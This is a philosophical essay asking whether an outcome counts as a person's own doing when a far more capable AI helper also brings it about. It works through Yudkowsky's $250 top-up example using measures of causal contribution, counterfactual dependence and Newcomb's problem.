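# Whether an outcome is self-directed when a more capable agent also pursues it

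## The case of the helper who wants the same outcome

An outcome is self-directed when it counts as a person's own doing. People can usually judge this without a theory. It is harder to judge when a second agent, the helper, wants the same outcome and also works towards it, and harder still when the helper is far more capable than the person. Philosophers of action, legal theorists and writers on artificial intelligence have all worked on parts of this problem.

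In *Free to Optimize*, an essay on what a good life would be like alongside very capable machines, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) imagines an AI that knows a person's mind and surroundings well enough to forecast what she will earn if it leaves her alone. The AI forecasts $999,750 but wants her to have at least $1,000,000, so it gives her $250. She then earns $999,750, exactly as she would have without the gift. Yudkowsky asks how much she has lived by her own strength.

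He gives two opposing answers. The first is that she made 99.975% of the money and the AI supplied the rest, so the million is almost entirely hers. The second is that if she had been going to do nothing, the AI would have foreseen that too and given her the full $1,000,000. On this view, she would have ended up with the same total whether or not she worked, so her attempt to steer towards it was an illusion.

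People on either side can agree on every fact of the case, including who paid what, in which order, and what the AI wanted. They disagree about whether what matters is what each agent did or what would have happened otherwise, so a closer look at the accounts will not settle the dispute.

### Optimising, and why the gap in ability matters

Yudkowsky uses "optimising" to mean pushing the future towards outcomes that stand high in one's preference ordering, the ranking of possible outcomes from worst to best. He had worked the idea out a year earlier in *Optimization* (2008), which uses a Toyota Corolla as an example. Almost none of the ways to arrange the car's atoms would give a vehicle of any kind, so whoever builds one has found one of the very few arrangements that work out of a huge number. Chess is similar, since a player has many legal moves and few winning ones.

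*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) turns this into a number. Count the outcomes that the agent ranks at least as high as the one it got, and compare them with all the outcomes that were possible:

power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one)

Twenty bits is enough to hit a target of about one in a million. Yudkowsky grants that nobody can calculate the exact figure for most real problems, and he offers it as an ideal for rougher measures to approximate.

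Suppose a year can end in 1,024 equally likely ways, and a person and her helper rank them the same way. The helper moves first and steers the year toward one of the best 16 endings, which takes log₂(1,024 ÷ 16), or 6 bits. She can still choose among those 16, and if she reaches the best one, she adds 4 bits. If the helper instead goes straight to the best ending, it exerts all 10 bits and she has nothing left to do.

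In the milder case, the person still has what Yudkowsky calls slack. Human helpers leave plenty of it, because they cannot exploit every connection between action and result that the person understands, and they cannot predict her in detail. The closest human example of care across a gap in intelligence is parents caring for children, and even parents cannot predict the future or steer a child very finely. A far more capable helper might be able to do both. The AI in the story can set the final total so exactly with so small a gift because it forecasts a working income to the dollar, which no human patron could do.

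However, the formula does not identify which agent brought about an outcome. It takes one outcome and one ranking, so it gives the same figure for two agents who share the ranking. The split into 6 bits and 4 depended on the stipulation that the helper moved first; the final outcome alone gives only the total of 10 bits. A reader of *Optimization* raised a related problem, that how good a car someone can build depends on the surrounding society as well as on the builder. Yudkowsky replied that this was one reason he spoke of optimisation processes and not simply of optimisers, since a nuclear power plant takes an economy and a history of science. That is a fair reply if the aim is to measure how improbable a power plant is, but it does not settle who deserves credit for the plant.

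*Free to Optimize* describes two ways strong help can go wrong. It can remove the links between a person's choices and the outcome she wants, or it can seem so reliable that she stops trying. Yudkowsky's example of lost motivation is a child with a hundred-million-dollar trust fund, who still has things to do but little reason to do them. This loss of motivation depends on what the person believes, but Yudkowsky rejects preventing it by hiding the helper's readiness to step in. He argues that people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

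The philosopher Toby Ord questioned this in the comments, asking whether two people in identical brain states could really be having different amounts of fun. Yudkowsky said yes, because he meant "fun" as a term for what is worth having, and a person in love with a real partner has something that a person deceived by a lifelike puppet lacks. Even if we don't accept all of his theory of value, whether the million in the $250 case is the earner's own doing depends on how it came about, and she could be mistaken about that. Yudkowsky's own remedy is a world with better but stable rules and no helper adjusting things person by person, and it also concerns the real links between choice and result.

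### How two causes can meet

Arguments about the case use a few causal terms. An event is a *but-for cause* of an outcome if the outcome would not have happened without it. Collins gives the standard example in *Counterfactuals, Causation, and Preemption*, where the bottle would not have shattered if Suzy had not thrown the rock. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, the but-for test is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in Anglo-American criminal law and in tort law, which covers civil wrongs. The test is attractive because it identifies whether someone's act made a difference. The wider term is *counterfactual dependence*. An outcome depends on a person's choice in this sense if it would have been different had she chosen differently.

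Suppose two people together carry a sofa that neither could lift alone. This is *joint causation*, in which each cause is necessary but not sufficient, so both carriers pass the but-for test. When two people culpably cause harm this way, the law commonly holds each of them liable for all of it.

In *overdetermination*, two causes both operate and each would have been enough. For example, two passengers press the stop button on a bus at the same instant, and either press would have stopped it. The Legal Theory Lexicon (2004) gives the example of Alice and Cynthia, members of a firing squad whose bullets pass through Ben's heart and brain at the same moment. Neither shot was necessary, so applying the but-for test to each woman in turn leads to the absurd conclusion that neither killed Ben. Courts reject this conclusion and hold culpable people liable when each did enough to bring about the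 harm.

In *pre-emption*, by contrast, one sufficient cause keeps the other from operating. Suppose two housemates hear the phone and both start to get up. The nearer one answers it, so the other sits down again. The second housemate would have answered if the first hadn't, but the first is still clearly the one who did.

The but-for test also has trouble with this. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair in 1973, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) explains with two assassins who take aim at a dictator. A fires, and B, seeing her pull the trigger, does not. The death does not depend on A's taking aim, because B would have shot the dictator otherwise. But once A's bullet is in the air, the death depends on it, since B has given up by then, and the bullet would not be in the air if A had not aimed. Lewis counts A as a cause because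 this chain of dependences connects her to the death, and no such chain connects B to it.

An *idle backup* is a helper who never acts but would have secured the outcome if the person had failed. For example, a father walks behind his daughter's bicycle, ready to catch her, and she rides to the end of the street without a wobble.

The $250 case is hard partly because it fits two of these patterns at once. Judged by the payments alone, it is joint causation, since reaching a million takes both the $999,750 and the $250, however unequal they are. But the AI would also have supplied the other $999,750 if it had foreseen the person idling, so for that larger sum it looks like an idle backup.

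The resemblance is imperfect because the father can catch his daughter at any moment, whereas the AI pays once, based on a forecast, and leaves. If the earner then stopped working despite the forecast, she would end up with $250. Whether that possibility should count when the forecast is so good is part of the dispute over Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has already acted on its prediction.

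### Autonomy, control and responsibility

The question of whether the million was the earner's own doing might be about her *autonomy* (whether she governs her life by her own values and judgement), her *control* (whether she has the power to make the outcome go one way or another), or her *responsibility* (whether she is open to praise or blame for it). These often go together, but they don't have to.

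A person can have autonomy without control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes a group of theories on which people govern themselves so long as their motives agree with their own point of view. By that standard, an addict who cannot resist a drug and does not object to this is autonomous, even though she cannot control whether she takes it. Control without autonomy is also possible. A voter might cast the deciding vote after an upbringing that indoctrinated her so thoroughly that she cannot question her own attitudes. She controls the result, but on theories that tie autonomy to a person's own reasoning, her indoctrinators are governing her.

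Responsibility differs from control in much the same way. A toddler at a light switch controls whether the room is light or dark, but nobody seriously blames him for the dark. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, very young children generally lack the capacities that responsibility requires. Alice, by contrast, had no control over whether Ben lived, because he would have died whatever she did, but if the shooting was murder she is as open to blame as Cynthia.

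Causing something is also not enough to make someone morally responsible for it. In his chapter of O'Connor and Sandis's *A Companion to the Philosophy of Action* (2010), John Martin Fischer mentions someone whose loud sneeze wakes a baby. The sneezer is causally responsible for waking the baby, but it doesn't follow that anyone may hold it against him. For Fischer, being morally responsible means being an appropriate target of responses such as resentment or gratitude.

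Philosophers disagree about how responsibility is related to autonomy, though none of those discussed here treats the two as the same thing. Fischer thinks that autonomy requires responsibility and also what he describes as listening to one's own voice. On his view, a man who takes all his opinions from a friend might be to blame for a cruel remark without being autonomous in making it. The encyclopedia's entry on autonomy suggests that a person might also govern herself without being able to tell right from wrong, and so do wrong without being to blame. Michael McKenna (2005), in *The relationship between autonomous and morally responsible agency*, argues that on one reasonable account of autonomy, neither autonomy nor responsibility is necessary for the other. Some of this disagreement is probably about the word "autonomy", which Fischer uses for something more demanding than bare self-government.

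The distinction narrows the dispute in the $250 case to the earner's control over the total. Nothing in the story suggests that the AI changed what she valued or how she decided to work, so her autonomy seems intact, and few would deny her credit for the work itself. The comparison with the idler casts doubt on her control, but showing that she also lost autonomy or responsibility would take a further argument.

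Four views differ on what makes such an outcome self-directed. On the contribution view, the outcome is the person's own in proportion to her contribution share, the fraction of it credited to what she did. On the dependence view, it is hers to the extent that it varies with her choice. The dependence function describes this variation by giving the outcome for each thing she might do, with the helper's responses included. On the preference view, the outcome is hers if her preference is decisive, meaning that her preference settles what happens because it is hers, whoever carries it out. On the two-source view, the outcome can originate wholly in the person and also wholly in the helper, so neither one's claim reduces the other's.

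## The view that self-direction is the person's share of the contribution

The person in the $250 case earned $999,750 of her $1,000,000. On the contribution view, that is enough to answer Yudkowsky's question about how much she lived by her own strength, regardless of what the AI would have paid her if she had not worked.

The view is attractive partly because it concerns what people did. The earner's wages and the AI's transfer both appear in her bank statement, whereas nobody observes what she would have received if she had been idle. We usually give credit on this basis. If Anna cooks dinner, her guests thank her, and they remain grateful even if they learn that her sister would otherwise have cooked the same meal.

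The view also allows for degrees of self-direction. It would be strange if a gift of $250 and a gift of $900,000 had the same effect on whether the earner's fortune was her own. Demirtas (2022), in *Causation comes in degrees*, argues that much everyday thought relies on a graded notion of causation, as when people ask which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. However, *More of a Cause?* (2019) treats the appearance of degrees as an illusion.

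A case in Kaiserman's *Cause and Context* (2016) suggests that contribution captures something that counterfactual dependence misses. The chair of a company committee has two votes, and each of the other three members has one. All four vote against replacing some outdated equipment, which later injures an employee. Any one of them, including the chair, could have voted the other way without changing the result. If only dependence mattered, no member would have any share in the injury. Kaiserman thinks the chair contributed more to the injury than each of the others because the chair cast two votes, and this seems right.

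People tend to credit joint work in the same way. Beebee and Kaiserman (2020), in *Causal Contribution in War*, use the example of *Good Omens*, a novel that Terry Pratchett and Neil Gaiman wrote together. It makes no sense to say that Pratchett authored the book more than Gaiman did, but he could have contributed more to authoring it, perhaps by having most of the ideas or doing most of the research.

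In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) imagine that one co-author had the guiding idea but did almost no other work. Another worked the most hours, but on tasks anyone could have done, such as the bibliography, and a third wrote most of the words. They hold that there is no sensible answer to who contributed more until somebody specifies more of what. Whether or not this discredits degrees of causation in general, the contribution view needs a unit for measuring contributions. The $250 case supplies one, which makes it unusually favourable to the view. With a novel, someone would have to choose between ideas, hours and words before working out any share.

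### Adding up the money

Even with dollars as the unit, we might want to divide either the earner's final balance, which is a sum and has parts, or the event of her ending up with at least $1,000,000, which either happens or does not. Baron and colleagues make a similar distinction between how much of an outcome someone caused and how much she caused it. If one director's negligence costs a company $1,000,000 and another's costs it $100,000, each has caused part of the losses. But if two people kill a third, neither has caused more of the death than the other.

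For the balance, the obvious method is addition. Divide what the person earned by the total:

$999,750 ÷ $1,000,000 = 99.975%

This figure is Yudkowsky's, and he puts the AI's share at 0.025%. The present author calculated the other shares for the earner and her helper from the amounts in Yudkowsky's story.

*Free to Optimize* also describes an AI that gives the person a flat $1,000,000 and leaves her to earn another $999,750. Her share of the total is $999,750 ÷ $1,999,750, or 49.99%. In another variant, the AI pays the same $1,000,000 because it wants her to have exactly $1,999,750. Her share by this calculation is still 49.99%, since the payments are the same.

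The earner does the same work in all these cases, yet her share falls by half when the AI is more generous. Someone who holds the contribution view can reply that she still produced $999,750, which is now a smaller part of a larger fortune. That describes the fortune fairly, but it is less clear that she directed her life any less because somebody else added to her savings.

### How close each cause came to being enough

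Reaching a million is an event, so addition does not apply to it directly. Kaiserman's measure for events starts with the causes that together produced the outcome. They must be jointly sufficient for it in the circumstances, and no smaller selection of them would have been sufficient. Kaiserman compares this to Alice and Bob surrounding a tree by joining hands. Surrounding the tree is all or nothing, but if Alice has longer arms, she contributes more because she comes closer to reaching round it by herself.

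To measure how close each cause came to being enough, Kaiserman takes the probability of the outcome given that cause and the background conditions. Dividing by the sum of these probabilities turns them into shares:

share of cause *i* = P(outcome | cause *i*, background) ÷ Σⱼ P(outcome | cause *j*, background)

Beebee and Kaiserman illustrate this with a car crash caused by both a driver's drunkenness and a rainstorm. If the probability of a crash was 0.9 given the drunkenness and 0.2 given the rain, then the drunkenness contributed 0.9 ÷ 1.1, or 0.82, and the rain contributed 0.18.

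In the committee case, three of the five votes were enough to pass the motion. Kaiserman assumes that each member had an even chance of voting for it, independently of the others. The probability of the injury is then 0.875 given the chair's vote and 0.625 given any other member's vote. The chair and one colleague together had enough votes, and their shares in causing the injury that way are 0.58 and 0.42. The three ordinary members also had enough votes without the chair, and each has a one-third share in causing the injury that way. So when several sets of causes were each sufficient, the measure gives a member's share for each set they belong to, but no overall share.

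Applying this to the earner takes some care, because the AI bases its gift on a forecast of her work. Anyone who saw it give her exactly $250 could infer that she was about to earn $999,750. The million is therefore very probable given the gift, even though the gift didn't cause her earnings. Kaiserman handles such misleading correlations by asking how probable the outcome would be if someone intervened from outside to bring about the cause.

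Suppose that if someone forced the AI to pay $250 regardless of its forecast, the earner would have a 10% chance of making the other $999,750. Suppose also that if someone guaranteed her $999,750 in earnings, she would have a 90% chance of finding another $250 somewhere. Her share is then 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1), or 90%.

If she were a more dependable worker, with a 90% chance of earning the $999,750, her share would drop to 50%, because the $250 would then come as close to being enough as the $999,750 does. Yet she and the AI would still do exactly what they did before. This is an odd result if the share is meant to measure how far the million was her own doing. The problem doesn't depend on the invented probabilities. Beebee and Kaiserman note that if the rainstorm was a freak event and the driver only slightly drunk, the drunkenness contributed a negligible amount, so the driver's share would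 rise if such storms were common. They conclude that degrees of contribution are very sensitive to details outside the agent's action. The same delivery of munitions to a front line can contribute a lot to a threat in some circumstances and little in others.

These figures also depend on leaving the AI's policy out of the background conditions. If we hold fixed both the policy of ensuring a million and the accuracy of the forecast, her work doesn't need any particular gift alongside it, because the policy guarantees that any shortfall will be covered. The two payments then fail the requirement that neither be redundant, so there is no joint causation to divide.

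### Counting the sets that needed her

*Degrees of Causation* (Braham and van Hees, 2009) starts from the *NESS test*, which counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. In one of the paper's examples, three walkers lift a tree trunk off an injured jogger, though two could have managed it. No walker's effort was necessary for the rescue, so the but-for test implies that none of them caused it. The NESS test counts each walker as a cause, because any two of them could have lifted the trunk together but neither could have lifted it alone.

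The test shows only whether an action was a cause, so Braham and van Hees measure an action's share by counting how often it passes. They consider every possible selection from the actions that people performed. An action is *critical* to a selection that is sufficient for the outcome if the rest of the selection would not have been enough. Its share is the number of selections to which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all the actions. The walkers get a third each. In Kaiserman's committee, the chair's vote is critical to six selections and each of the other votes to two, so the chair's share is a half and each other member's is a sixth.

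This is a generalised form of the normalised *Penrose–Banzhaf index*, a measure of voting power. The index counts how often each voter could turn a winning coalition into a losing one by leaving it, and scales the counts so they add up to 1.

Braham and van Hees reject the seemingly simpler method of counting only minimal selections, which contain nothing superfluous. Their counterexample is a five-person committee in which one member can carry a motion alone and the other four need three votes between them. When all five vote in favour, the powerful member belongs to one minimal selection, her own vote, while each of the others belongs to three. She would get 1/13 and each of them 3/13, although she can do alone whatever they can do together. Counting critical selections gives her 11/23 and each of the others 3/23, which is more plausible.

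The earner's wages and the $250 are sufficient only together for having at least $1,000,000. Each is critical once, so the measure splits the contribution 50/50. Kaiserman objects that the measure treats any two such joint causes as equal, whatever their size. The objection looks justified here, since the wages are 3,999 times the $250.

Braham and van Hees have a partial remedy. Suppose one firm dumps two litres of a toxin into a river and another dumps half a litre, where one litre is enough to kill the fish. They treat every half-litre as a separate action, so the larger firm performs four and the smaller firm one. Any two of these actions are enough to kill the fish, so all five have equal shares, which gives the larger firm 80% and the smaller firm 20%.

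The same procedure works for dollars. The largest amount that divides the wages, the gift and the target exactly is $250, so the earner supplies 3,999 units and the AI supplies one. Reaching the million takes all 4,000 units, so each gets 1/4,000 and her share is 99.975%, the same as by addition. With the flat gift, she supplies 3,999 of 7,999 units. Any 4,000 would be enough, so her share is 49.99%. But if we don't divide the payments into units, the flat gift is sufficient by itself and her wages are never critical, so her share is zero.

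Dividing payments into units makes sense because any $250 is worth the same as any other. Dividing the co-authors' contributions this way would not help, since a guiding idea and a bibliography have no common unit.

### Averaging over the orders of joining

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, comes from the theory of cooperative games. Suppose the participants join a project one at a time, and each gets credit for what she adds to the result when she joins. A participant's Shapley value is her average credit over all the possible joining orders. With two participants, it is the average of what she adds when she joins first and what she adds when she joins second.

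We need a figure for what each participant would produce alone. For the earner it is $999,750. For the AI we could use the $250 that it actually paid, in which case the Shapley value gives the same shares as addition. But if "alone" means that the earner stays idle, the AI would produce $1,000,000, because its policy is to make up whatever is missing. Using that figure:

- **With the $250 top-up**, she adds $999,750 if she joins first and nothing if she joins last, since the AI alone would already have brought the total to $1,000,000. Her average is $499,875, which is 49.99% of the million.
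- **With the flat gift**, she adds $999,750 in either order, which is 49.99% of $1,999,750.
- **With the AI that ensures exactly $1,999,750**, she adds $999,750 if she joins first and nothing if she joins last. Her average is again $499,875, but this is only 25.0% of the total.

The flat gift leaves her with twice as much credit in dollars as the top-up does. The percentages for the two agree to two decimal places only because the total has also almost doubled, so the match is misleading.

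If the outcome is just having at least $1,000,000, we can score it as 1 when it happens and 0 when it does not. If the participants are the two actual payments in the top-up case, neither reaches the million alone, so whichever is added last makes the difference and the split is 50/50. If we instead count the AI as able to pay everything, it reaches the million alone. The earner, who would fall $250 short on her own, then adds nothing whether she is counted first or second, so her share is 0 and the AI's is 100%.

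Braham and van Hees considered and rejected an index of voting power based on Shapley's work. One axiom behind the Shapley value, *additivity*, requires that when two games merge into one, each player's value in the new game is the sum of her values in the old ones. They see no reason to expect this of causes, because merging two situations can change which actions the outcome requires. Their objection is stronger for an event, such as passing a threshold, than for a total in dollars, where the axiom seems harmless because the income from two jobs adds up.

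### Why the answers differ

The person's share in each case depends on what we are dividing and on what we count as the helper's part in it:

| Outcome | Method | $250 top-up | Flat $1,000,000 | Exactly $1,999,750 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final total | Addition | 99.975% | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| Final total | Shapley value, using the AI's policy | 49.99% | 49.99% | 25.0% |
| At least $1,000,000 | Critical selections or Shapley value, two whole payments | 50% | 0% | 0% |
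| At least $1,000,000 | Critical selections, units of $250 | 99.975% | 49.99% | 49.99% |
| At least $1,000,000 | Shapley value, using the AI's policy | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An AI that makes a flat gift and one that aims for an exact total both pay $1,000,000, so the calculation distinguishes them only if it uses the AI's policy. If the person had been idle, the first AI would still have paid $1,000,000, but the second would have paid the full $1,999,750. Using the policy therefore takes into account what the AI could and would have done, and in the second case it lowers the earner's share because of payments the AI would have made if the person had been idle.

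This goes against the contribution view's idea that credit depends on what each agent actually did. Suppose the earner was going to make $1,000,000 unaided, so the AI would have paid nothing. The AI could still have produced the million alone, so each of them would add $1,000,000 by joining first and nothing by joining last, and the Shapley value would give the AI half the credit. Someone who holds the contribution view should surely reject this, and so should count only the payments. What an idle earner would have received is a question for the dependence view.

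Some hypothetical questions remain even if we count only actual payments. To find out whether the wages were critical, we have to ask whether the gift would have been enough without them. Kaiserman's probabilities also concern what would tend to happen if only one of the causes were in place. Adding up the balance avoids such questions because the balance already comes in parts, but an event like reaching a million does not. So the view's claim to rest only on the record of actual payments is strong for the final total and much weaker for the threshold, which was what the AI cared about.

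### What a share implies for autonomy, control and responsibility

A large share of the contribution is at most a rough sign of autonomy. Living by one's own strength suggests that one's effort went into the result, and the earner's 99.975% reflects this well. But someone working under threat could earn the same $999,750 without governing her life by her own values. Someone else might decide, after careful thought, to live on a relative's money while she writes poetry. She contributes nothing to her income but may be far more autonomous than the forced worker.

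A share does not measure control either. The firm that dumped half a litre of toxin has 20% of the contribution to the death of the fish, though it could neither have killed them alone nor saved them. With the flat gift, counting in units of $250, the earner has 49.99% of the contribution to reaching a million, even though the AI's payment had already secured the million. The view does better in the top-up case, because the total still depends on her work once the AI has paid and left. The defender of the 99.975% answer in *Free to Optimize* makes this reply. It shows that she has control given the gift, but not that she has control given the policy that set its size.

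Causal contribution is most closely connected with responsibility, and Kaiserman defends this connection for tort law. The law now usually holds a defendant liable for all of a loss or none of it, but Kaiserman would make the defendant liable only to the degree that the wrongdoing contributed to the harm. If a driver's drunkenness contributed 0.82 to a crash and a storm contributed the rest, the driver would owe 82% of the victim's losses.

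Braham and van Hees are more cautious about moving from shares to responsibility. In one of their cases, a junior officer orders the wrongful execution of a prisoner while a senior officer, whose orders would have taken precedence, stays silent. The order and the silence have equal shares in the death, but the senior officer is more responsible because he had the authority to stop it. They also argue that a person with no share may be open to blame. For example, someone who votes for a harmful proposal may avoid contributing to the outcome only by luck, because her vote was not critical to any winning selection of votes.

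Both points apply to the earner. Suppose she made her $999,750 by fraud, and the AI knew this when it added the $250. Her share of the total is still 99.975%, but it doesn't follow that the AI deserves only one four-thousandth of the blame. The AI's blame would depend on what it knew, what it intended and whether it could have stopped her.

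## The view that self-direction is dependence on the person's choice

Suppose a woman rows across a lake in a boat with a quiet electric motor. The motor corrects her course and makes up for any stroke she misses, so she reaches the same jetty at the same time however she rows. If she rows well, she might supply nearly all of the power, giving her a contribution share close to 100%. But she isn't steering the boat, because she would have reached the jetty even if she had rowed toward the opposite shore.

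On the dependence view, an outcome is a person's own doing to the extent that it varies with her choice. The case for this view rests on what it means to steer. Turning a car's wheel left takes the car somewhere different from turning it right. If every position of the wheel led to the same place, the driver would not be steering, however hard she worked at the wheel.

Deliberation also seems to presuppose dependence. Gibbard and Harper (1981), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, hold that a person weighing a major decision should ask what would happen if she performed each act she is considering. If an outcome would be the same whichever act she chose, she has nothing to decide about that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that he will either pass an exam or fail it, and that studying is wasted effort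 in both cases. He is wrong because studying makes him more likely to pass. But if a helper were going to make sure that he passed whatever he did, studying would be wasted effort, at least if passing was his only reason to study.

Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* presents the two answers to the $250 case as a conversation. The second speaker, who defends the dependence view, rejects the objection that physics settles everyone's future anyway and that a helper therefore takes nothing away. The speaker replies that the person is part of physics, so if her decision determines her future, physics determines it through her. The threat comes from a separate agent that surveys the alternatives and picks the outcome before she can. This seems right, because even in a deterministic world, the car goes left if the driver turns left.

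### Four ways to help

Let *w* be what the earner makes from her own work in a year. The dependence function gives her final total for each value of *w*. Here it is for four arrangements, on the assumption that the helper's payment responds to her earnings wherever its policy says it should:

| Arrangement | Final total | *w* = $0 | *w* = $500,000 | *w* = $999,750 | *w* = $1,200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
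| No helper | *w* | $0 | $500,000 | $999,750 | $1,200,000 |
| Top-up to a floor | the larger of *w* and $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Flat gift | *w* + $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 | $1,999,750 | $2,200,000 |
| Exact total | $1,999,750, for any *w* up to that sum | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 | $1,999,750 |

When she earns $999,750, the helper pays $1,000,000 whether it gives a flat gift or aims for an exact total, so she ends up with the same amount of money and her share by addition is 49.99% either way. But with the flat gift, as the second speaker puts it, "Every dollar you earned was a real added dollar." If she had earned $100 less, she would have ended up $100 poorer, whereas a helper that wanted an exact total would have made up the difference.

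The second speaker therefore accepts that an AI giving someone $1,000,000 can interfere less with her life than one giving her $250, a conclusion the first speaker finds ridiculous. The larger gift helps her more, but her total can still vary with her work.

A reader of *Free to Optimize* suggested asking whether the possible outcomes differ in proportion to how much the person's possible actions differ. Suppose she could earn at most $1,200,000 in the year. The difference between her best effort and no effort is then $1,200,000, both without a helper and with the flat gift. With the floor, the difference is $200,000, or about 17% as much, and with the exact total it is zero.

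The floor therefore leaves her more control than the exact total does, because she can still rise above it. Below $1,000,000, each dollar she earns reduces the top-up by a dollar, in effect a 100% tax, but she keeps everything she earns above that. If she could earn at most $900,000, the floor makes her total constant, whereas if she could earn $5,000,000, her total can still vary by $4,000,000. A policy that treats everyone alike can thus leave the most capable people with most of their control over the outcome and other people with none.

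Another reader compared the AI to government benefits, and preferred fixed rules to an official who decides case by case what each person should get. Someone else proposed an unconditional income for everyone, which works like the flat gift. A benefit that only tops people up to a minimum works like the floor. The dependence view gives a reason to prefer the unconditional income, though concerns about cost might outweigh that reason.

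Using the whole function also improves on a yes-or-no test such as the but-for test, which suits an outcome that either happens or doesn't, such as a bottle shattering, better than one that varies in amount, such as a sum of money. Lewis (2004), in *Causation as Influence*, concedes that the simplest counterfactual analysis fails. His later account uses a pattern of dependences. In the definition Goh (2020) quotes, one event influences another if a substantial range of "not-too-distant" alterations to the first would have led to alterations in the second, at least some of which differ from each other.

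By this standard, her work influences her total under the flat gift but not under the exact total. Under the floor, the answer depends on which alterations count as too distant, because an extra $100 of earnings would have left her at $1,000,000 but an extra $1,000 would have taken her to $1,000,750. Lewis meant influence as a theory of causation, and *Frankfurt-Style Counterexamples to Influence Theory of Causation* (Jovanovic, 2025) disputes that theory. The idea can still be useful for describing what somebody can steer, even if it fails as an account of every cause.

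### What she would have had if she had not worked

The table assumes that the AI would have paid a different amount if the person had worked less. In the story, though, the AI makes a forecast, pays her $250 and leaves. If we hold that payment fixed, she would have had $250 if she had been idle, and the dependence function is *w* + $250. If we let the forecast change with her choice, she would have had $1,000,000 if she had been idle, and the function is the one in the table.

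If we hold fixed the $1,000,000 payment from the AI that wants her to have exactly $1,999,750, her total is *w* + $1,000,000, the same function as for the flat gift. The difference between those two helpers therefore disappears unless we let the forecast vary, and that difference was the best evidence that the dependence view captures something the payments leave out.

The first speaker in *Free to Optimize* holds the payment fixed and says that the future obviously depends on the person's work. The second replies, "I one-box on Newcomb's Problem", and therefore thinks that if the person had decided not to work, the AI would have paid the full million.

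Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. She can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that she would one-box, and nothing if it predicted that she would two-box. She knows all of this.

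Whatever is in the opaque box, she will get $1,000 more by taking both. This argument relies on *dominance*, the principle that one should choose an option that is better in every possible state of the world. But suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time. If she treats her choice as evidence about the prediction, she can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 from taking only the opaque box, and only 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000 from taking both. This second argument relies on *expected utility*, calculated from conditional probabilities. The two principles had each seemed sound, but Nozick found that they conflict in this case.

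The earner's situation has the same structure. Her wages correspond to the money in the transparent box and the AI's gift to the contents of the opaque one. If she can either be idle or earn $999,750, there are four possibilities:

| | AI forecast idleness and paid $1,000,000 | AI forecast work and paid $250 |
|---|---|---|
| She is idle | $1,000,000 | $250 |
| She works | $1,999,750 | $1,000,000 |

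Within either column, working adds $999,750. The first speaker compares the two cells in the right-hand column, since the AI has paid $250. The second speaker compares the top-left and bottom-right cells, the only two that are possible if the AI never makes a mistake. Both contain $1,000,000.

### The case for holding the payment fixed

*Causal decision theory* judges an act by what it would cause rather than by what it would be evidence for. Arbital's *Causal decision theories* describes the relevant counterfactual as imagining the world exactly as it was up to the moment of decision, changing only the decision, and running events forward. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, similarly assesses an option by possible worlds that match the actual one in the facts that the decision does not causally affect. The AI's payment is one of those facts, because it came before her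 decision. So if she had been idle, she would have ended up with $250.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends the distinction between evidence and causation with the example of two players who think alike, are isolated from each other, and must each decide whether to cooperate. If one cooperates, that is strong evidence that the other will too, but it doesn't cause the other to cooperate. Similarly, if the earner stayed in bed all year, this would be excellent evidence that the AI had paid her a million, but it would not have put the money in her account. According to the encyclopedia, even if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is infallible, the two-boxer can still say that anyone who took one box would have done better by taking both.

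One-boxers usually respond that they end up richer. Similarly, in the earner's case, people whom the AI expects to be idle get a million and a free year, while people whom it expects to work get the same million but spend the year working. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. This is a reasonable answer about what to do once the money is there, since somebody who has received $250 would be foolish to copy the idlers in the hope of ending up like them.

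Both readings fit ordinary language. Lewis (1979) thinks that we normally keep the past fixed. In his example, Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday. If Jim asked Jack for help today, the quarrel would still have happened, and Jim would somehow have swallowed his pride. But Lewis allows that some contexts favour *backtracking*, in which we let the past vary with the present. In an example from *Two-boxing is irrational*, someone obsessive about getting eight hours of sleep gets up at 8am and says that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm. That sounds true, and so does the claim that if the earner had been idle, the AI would have predicted it.

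It is less clear that one-boxing commits anyone to the second speaker's counterfactual. *Two-boxing is irrational* defends one-boxing but accepts that, if we do not backtrack, a one-boxer would have got more by taking both boxes. It argues that such a counterfactual cannot justify an action by itself. Suppose a businessman's only aim is to make more than his rival would have made in his place. If he believes the rival would have made $1,000,000, he has a further aim that he can state without "would have", which is to make more than $1,000,000. A committed two-boxer has no further aim of this kind that favours taking both boxes. He believes the opaque box is empty, so he thinks he would get nothing by taking it alone, and this gives him the aim of getting more than nothing. But because the predictor is so reliable, he cannot deny that he will get more than nothing if he does take only one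 box, so this aim gives him no reason to prefer two-boxing.

Many two-boxers would reject the principle behind this argument. It still matters to the dispute about the earner, because someone can one-box for reasons of this kind and agree with the first speaker about what would have happened. Carlson (1998), in *Fischer on backtracking and Newcomb's problem*, reports that John Martin Fischer thinks a two-boxer can accept the backtracking counterfactuals and still take both boxes because of dominance. Carlson argues that this fails, but if Fischer is right, a two-boxer could agree with the second speaker's counterfactual.

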